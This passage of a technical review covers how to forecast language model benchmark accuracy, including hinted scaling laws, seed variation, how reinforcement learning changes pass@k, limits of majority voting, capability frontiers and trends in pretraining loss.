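- **Truncation** gives the model the first part of a reference solution. H is the fraction it can read.
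- **Masking** gives it the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** brings in a stronger model, the teacher, while the weaker one writes its answer. Before picking each token, the system adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible tokens to the weaker model's own scores.

Accuracy rises smoothly with H. Without hints, the Delphi models' accuracy on GSM8K starts to rise only at about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP up scores above 7%. Truncation has little effect until most of the solution is visible.

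Stronger hints have much the same effect as more training compute, and the forecasts use this as in the following invented example. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs 80% of the words to reach 25% accuracy, and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP needs 60%. If every further tenfold increase in compute replaces another 20% of the words, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP will reach 25% without hints. The forecast depends on that rate staying constant. If each later tenfold increase replaced only 15% of the words, reaching 25% without hints would take 10²⁴ FLOP.

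The fitted law is

accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(w₁ log₁₀ C + w₂H + w₃)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor that allows for a flat stretch of low scores, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and the three w's are fitted weights. Above the floor, increasing H by one has the same effect as w₂/w₁ orders of magnitude of compute. After fitting the law to small models at every hint level, a forecaster sets H to zero and C to the compute of the planned model.

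On Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law, using logit mixing, to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The law predicted the 25.9% accuracy of the model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points. A standard S-shaped law, fitted to the same models' scores without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP. Fitted to only the three smallest models, it gave a prediction that was too high, which shows how little the flat scores constrain the standard law.

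On the −log scale, a 3-point miss is an error of 8–9%. The hinted law was therefore about as accurate as the Pythia forecasts of pass@1 from compute, but it extrapolated over three orders of magnitude instead of two.

Truncation and masking were less reliable on their own. When forecasts on Delphi extrapolated over more than a tenfold increase in compute, those from masking were substantially too low and those from truncation were substantially too high. The researchers therefore averaged the two. This worked well, but partly because the errors had opposite signs, and they may not cancel on another benchmark.

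The other tests used released model families that had further training: Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons.

The standard law was sometimes a very weak baseline. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly 100% of the AIME problems. The model solved 12%, so a forecast of zero would have been far closer. The hinted forecast was off by only 3 points, and that small error is more impressive than its win over the standard law. Of the five families, only Delphi was built for scaling experiments with a single data recipe, so irregularities in the others may have affected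 both methods.

Hints also help compare weak models, because they widen the gaps between scores while mostly preserving the order. One hinted attempt per problem gave as accurate a ranking of the nearly tied models as about five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Several training runs at each size

Two models trained with the same recipe can differ because of the random seed, which determines things like the starting values of the parameters. Most Delphi budgets originally had only one training run. Van Adrichem and colleagues did more runs, so that every budget below the largest had three, and averaged the results. This reduced the mean error of logit mixing from 10.2 percentage points to 3.3 over nine forecasts of the largest model, each using a different set of smaller models.

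Drawing more answers from a single model can't remove this noise, because it comes from training. The extra training runs need little compute, since three models at 10²⁰ FLOP together take 0.3% as much as one target model at 10²³ FLOP. The Pythia backtests used a family with one main training run per size, so variation between runs may also account for some of their error.

Hinting needs fewer answers than sampling until a success. For masking, the researchers drew 384 answers per GSM8K problem from every Delphi model except the largest, while the Pythia experiments used at least 16,384. Logit mixing took about 960 and also had to run the teacher for every token. The teacher has 8 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the smallest Delphi model, so it accounts for most of the compute when the weaker model is small.

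### Pass@k as a hint

Giving a model more attempts also makes a benchmark easier, so van Adrichem and colleagues tried pass@k as a hint. They set H = log₂ k, so H = 0 is a single attempt and each further unit doubles the number of attempts. They fitted the same law and used it to predict accuracy at H = 0. The forecasts were generally better than the standard law's, but worse than the average of masking and truncation.

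Another of their experiments helps explain this. They tested a deliberately useless hint that reveals the final answer with probability H. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) times the accuracy without hints, so two models that score zero without hints score the same at every value of H. They prove that no hint can improve a forecast if accuracy with the hint depends only on accuracy without it.

When success is rare, pass@k depends almost entirely on pass@1. At large k, it also reflects how widely the success rate per attempt varies across problems. Giving a model a partial solution tests whether it can complete the reasoning from there, which pass@k does not measure.

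The forecasts in all these experiments were for a single attempt. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether hints improve forecasts of pass@100 or pass@10,000.

### What hinting requires

Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem, with the final answer removed so that the model can't copy it. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had frontier models write ten correct solutions per problem, then had a model rewrite them without the answers.

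This limits which problems a forecast can cover. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but the tests used only 176. The researchers left out questions with images or multiple-choice answers, and any they couldn't generate a correct solution for. Hinting therefore can't directly forecast when a model will solve a problem nobody has solved. For problems that only people can solve, experts would have to write the solutions.

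Logit mixing also needs a teacher that is stronger than the models in the fit, uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and gives access to its token scores. For Delphi, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the reference solution in its prompt met these conditions. Most of the other families required a teacher from the same family, and the results were less reliable. With the Qwen2.5 models, moderate hints even made the smaller models perform better than the larger ones, because the smaller models' token scores were closer together and the teacher influenced them more. Rescaling the teacher's token scores largely fixed this and reduced the error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

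They suggest extending the approach to agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. As a hint, they could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. They haven't tested this on agents or on safety evaluations, where a single attempt can cost thousands of dollars.

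## From base models to the systems people use

Nearly all the laws so far describe base models. Before releasing a model, developers train it further, usually on example answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). The finished system normally has to return one answer, even if it generates a hundred. Its developer may also have changed methods since training the small models used for the forecast. For all these reasons, the accuracy users see can differ from what a fitted law predicts.

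### Reinforcement learning at large k

In the kind of RL most relevant here, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more probable. This raises the success probability p on problems the model already sometimes solves, so pass@1 goes up. But if every answer to a problem is wrong, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The reward also doesn't depend on how varied the answers are, so the model may converge on one approach and stop using others that would occasionally have worked.

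In an invented example, p follows a Beta(0.3, 2.7) distribution before RL and a Beta(0.15, 0.35) distribution after it. RL increases the number of problems with p near 1, but also the number with p near 0.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 51% |
| 100 | 68% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 83% |

RL triples pass@1, but the base model has the higher pass@k from just under 60 attempts onward. A perfect forecast of the base model's accuracy would underestimate the trained system's by 20 points at one attempt and overestimate it by 9 points at a thousand.

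Yue and colleagues (2025) started a dispute by reporting this pattern in real models. They found that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions at large k, and they argue that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers. Yuan and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failures on others. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues point out that the answer affects how to spend compute. More should go to pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing patterns, and more to RL if it finds new solutions.

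Comparing pass@k before and after RL can't show whether RL made any new problems solvable, because pass@k is averaged over problems. If RL made some problems solvable for the first time but made a larger number unsolvable, the average would still fall.

### RL on chess puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues studied the dispute in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made up entirely of chess moves. Each trace lists several possible continuations of a position before choosing one. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL across four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

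Before RL, the split between parameters and tokens that minimised loss at each pretraining budget was also close to the best split for pass@1 and pass@16. This supports the argument that one split per budget suits any number of attempts, at least up to 16.

With RL, pass@1 kept rising in every run. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then slowly, but for the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise pass@16 further.

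The fine-tuning before RL also mattered. Training on solutions alone, without reasoning traces, raised pass@1 at every model size, but the gain in pass@16 shrank as the models got larger. Training on the traces gave a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles.

Shen and colleagues compared the probability the model gave each legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's distribution over moves, each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to a fixed power. A power of 2, for example, would turn odds of 3 to 1 between two moves into 9 to 1. RL did sharpen the distribution on average, but a single power fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot between positions.

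On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also often made the model's most likely move even more likely when that move was wrong, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Such gains and losses could explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

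Both sides of the dispute seem partly right, although the evidence for new solutions is weaker than it may look. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so making it the most likely move raises pass@1 much more than pass@16. Yue and colleagues' claim is about large k, and 16 attempts may be too few to test it.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

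Shen and colleagues then asked how well pretraining predicts pass@1 after RL. Their law is

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20),

where L is the pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute used for RL. The function f gives pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g is the amount that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

Models with lower loss tended to have higher pass@1 after RL. The absolute rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted pass@1 less well before RL, so in this setting, RL with a fixed recipe made forecasts of pass@1 better.

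The slope g rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (r = 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. According to the law, two models with equal loss have the same pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. With less RL, the model with the steeper slope has the lower pass@1 but improves faster. An overtrained model has usually seen many more tokens than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, so it should have the steeper slope and need a lot of RL to reach the same pass@1. This is an inference from a fitted formula, and Shen and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. Roberts and colleagues did find that the best ratios were less extreme after fine-tuning.

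The law can hold only over a limited range, since pass@1 can't rise above 100%. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already levelling off, which made the slopes misleadingly small. The law predicted held-out RL runs well when given the measured pretraining loss, but those runs came from the same experiments, so this is a much easier test than forecasting a larger model.

For pass@1, the best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. RL improved weakly pretrained models little, so at small budgets nearly all the compute had to go into pretraining. Shen and colleagues also used the law to search hypothetical models with up to 2 billion parameters. The predicted best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter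 model did.

These shares would probably be too high for a developer who plans to sample 16 answers and check them all, because RL did so little for pass@16. The best way to divide a budget between pretraining and RL depends on k, even if the best ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't.

RL may also weaken the case for overtraining. In the invented example, going from 10 to 100 attempts adds 29 points before RL but only 14 after. If RL flattens the curve like this, extra attempts help less, and the best model is larger than a law fitted to base models implies.

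To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion tokens onward, and ran RL on problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection. Checkpoints with lower loss again did better after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one model size and one pretraining run, so it can't test the law's trade-off between model size and training tokens. The results also cover only pass@1, so it is unclear whether pass@16 stays flat in mathematics as it did in chess.

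Other kinds of RL may be less regular. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents by RL alone. The agents' average score didn't extrapolate well, but a rating based on which of two agents did better on each test level extrapolated well over up to two orders of magnitude of compute. In one of the two games, the best model size also fell as compute grew over part of the compute range. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect scaling laws in every RL environment.

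### Choosing one answer without a verifier

When a system has no unit tests or proof checker, the simplest way to choose among its k answers is to return the most common one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive a ceiling for this method. As the number of attempts grows, the share of attempts giving each answer approaches the probability the model assigns to it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a benchmark, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems on which the most probable answer is correct.

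Suppose a benchmark has two problems, each with one common wrong answer. The model answers the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time.

| Attempts | Vote correct, first problem | Vote correct, second problem | Average accuracy of voting | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% | 43% | 80% |
| 11 | 75% | 8% | 42% | 99% |
| 101 | 98% | under 0.1% | 49% | over 99.9% |

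Pass@k is nearly 100% by 101 attempts, while the accuracy of voting never exceeds 50%. Voting accuracy dips slightly on its way to 50%, because it falls faster on the second problem than it rises on the first.

The correct answer can win a vote with less than half of the samples. If the model gives it 30% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes, it is still the most common answer. Bay and Yearick analysed published data in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. It gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on 45%.

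In those data, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and hardly improved after that, while pass@k kept rising to 88%. So for nearly half the problems, the model produced a correct answer that voting didn't select.

The consequences for small models are clearest on GSM8K, where Bay and Yearick reanalysed the samples from *Large Language Monkeys*:

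| Model | One attempt | Vote, 10,000 attempts | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@k on this benchmark than the larger model for the same inference compute. But without a verifier, 10,000 attempts by the smaller model are less accurate than one attempt by the larger model.

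This is not a problem for a forecast of pass@k, as long as nobody reads it as a forecast of the system's accuracy. Safety teams may still want pass@k itself, because someone misusing a model can often check whether each attempt works.

Roberts and colleagues' law can lead to a very poor choice of model when answers are chosen by voting. In the law, smaller models gain from making more attempts because more attempts always help. If voting levels off after about 64 attempts, halving the size of a model that can already make 64 gives it extra attempts that don't help. The best model is then the one that meets the Chinchilla condition, as long as it is small enough to make a few dozen attempts within the inference budget. A large inference budget is therefore better used to run a larger model than to collect thousands of votes.

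A learned reward model can do better than voting if it recognises correct answers that are rare. Bay and Yearick note that a perfect one would bring accuracy up to pass@k, and that real ones fall in between. A developer would need to measure the accuracy reached with the reward model for each candidate model, because a reward model that ranks one model's answers well may do worse on another's.

The case for RL also depends on how a system selects its answer. If RL moves the correct answer from second most common to most common, pass@16 may hardly change, but a system that votes now solves the problem. RL can also make a wrong answer that was already the most common even more common, so voting picks it more reliably. Both effects appeared in the chess experiments, so pass@16 alone is a poor guide to how much RL would help a system that votes.

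### The best score other developers have reached

An outsider usually knows only roughly how much compute a model used. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate the score such a model could reach with good further training. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks and open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below. This score follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

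These scores are for released models rather than base models, and the gap between the two depends on the task. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A law fitted to base models may therefore be fairly useful for predicting what a released system will know, but much less useful for predicting how well it will solve mathematics problems, where researchers most often use pass@k.

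Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH, where too many new models scored above the boundary. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree.

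This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because most of the periods were only three months long and the test covered only compute levels that earlier models had already reached. Small errors also matter, since if 96% of new models fall below the boundary instead of the intended 98%, twice as many as intended have exceeded it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

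In a longer and more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard behind the original data had closed. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models on most benchmarks. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary had risen mostly at high compute.

In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this increase comes from developers training models of the same size on more tokens, so it isn't all progress at fixed compute.

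Some of the rise on MATH could also come from models having seen the test problems. Zhang and colleagues looked for a related effect on AIME 2025 by comparing how models released before and after the competition did on it, relative to their scores on a set of MATH problems. They found no clear sign of one (p = 0.15). But all of those models came out after MATH, so this comparison can't rule out inflated MATH scores.

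A boundary of this kind is a useful check on forecasts. If a law fitted to one model family implies a limit far below what other developers have reached with similar compute, as with the 13.5% ceiling for Pythia on GSM8K, the limit probably comes from that family's training recipe. The boundary doesn't predict how far below it a particular model will score. It also isn't much help in choosing which model to train, because it is the same for all models with the same compute, however they divide that compute between parameters and tokens. All the scores are for single answers, so they don't show how much further attempts would help.

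### Compute as a moving yardstick

A scaling law fitted last year will underestimate this year's models if training now gets better results from the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured these gains by training models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better model designs and training methods improved them as much as 3.7 times the compute.

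If those two gains multiply, one FLOP spent on the 2025 recipe is worth about 44 FLOPs spent on the 2019 recipe. Suppose also that −log pass@k falls as C^(−0.25), with no irreducible term. If a law fitted to 2019 models forecasts a pass@k of 20% for a model trained with the 2025 recipe, the correct forecast would then be 54%. This is only an illustration, since Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

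In late 2026, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for the research organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a forecast extending the old trend for a year from February would be about 0.13 too high.

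This trend is plotted against time, so it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden jump came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, part of the jump is delayed progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes two weaknesses in the measurement: the held-out dataset is small, and OpenAI changed tokenizers during the period. He doubts that these explain the shape of the curve.

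Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Measuring loss directly avoids having to estimate how much each FLOP contributes, but it doesn't capture the effects of later training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz infers that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

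Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among systems whose base models had equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to closed models.

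The gains from RL also differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around when developers began using more RL and longer reasoning, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure uses a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent RL hasn't focused on tasks like this. A forecaster who accounts for new methods by raising the forecast for every benchmark by the same amount could therefore still be wrong on most benchmarks.

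A better training recipe can make every old forecast too pessimistic without changing which model is best to train, if it helps all the candidates equally. For example, lowering both removable terms of the loss by the same percentage leaves the best split of compute between parameters and tokens unchanged. But better data may not help all the candidates equally. If each new token is worth two old ones, only the token term shrinks, and with β = γ the best ratio of tokens to parameters halves, from 20 to 10.

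Small experiments can also lead developers to pick the wrong method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even hurt performance at low compute, and become valuable only in large training runs. In his invented example, a new design helps as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who compared designs only at 10²⁰ FLOP might well reject the new one because the gain was so small.
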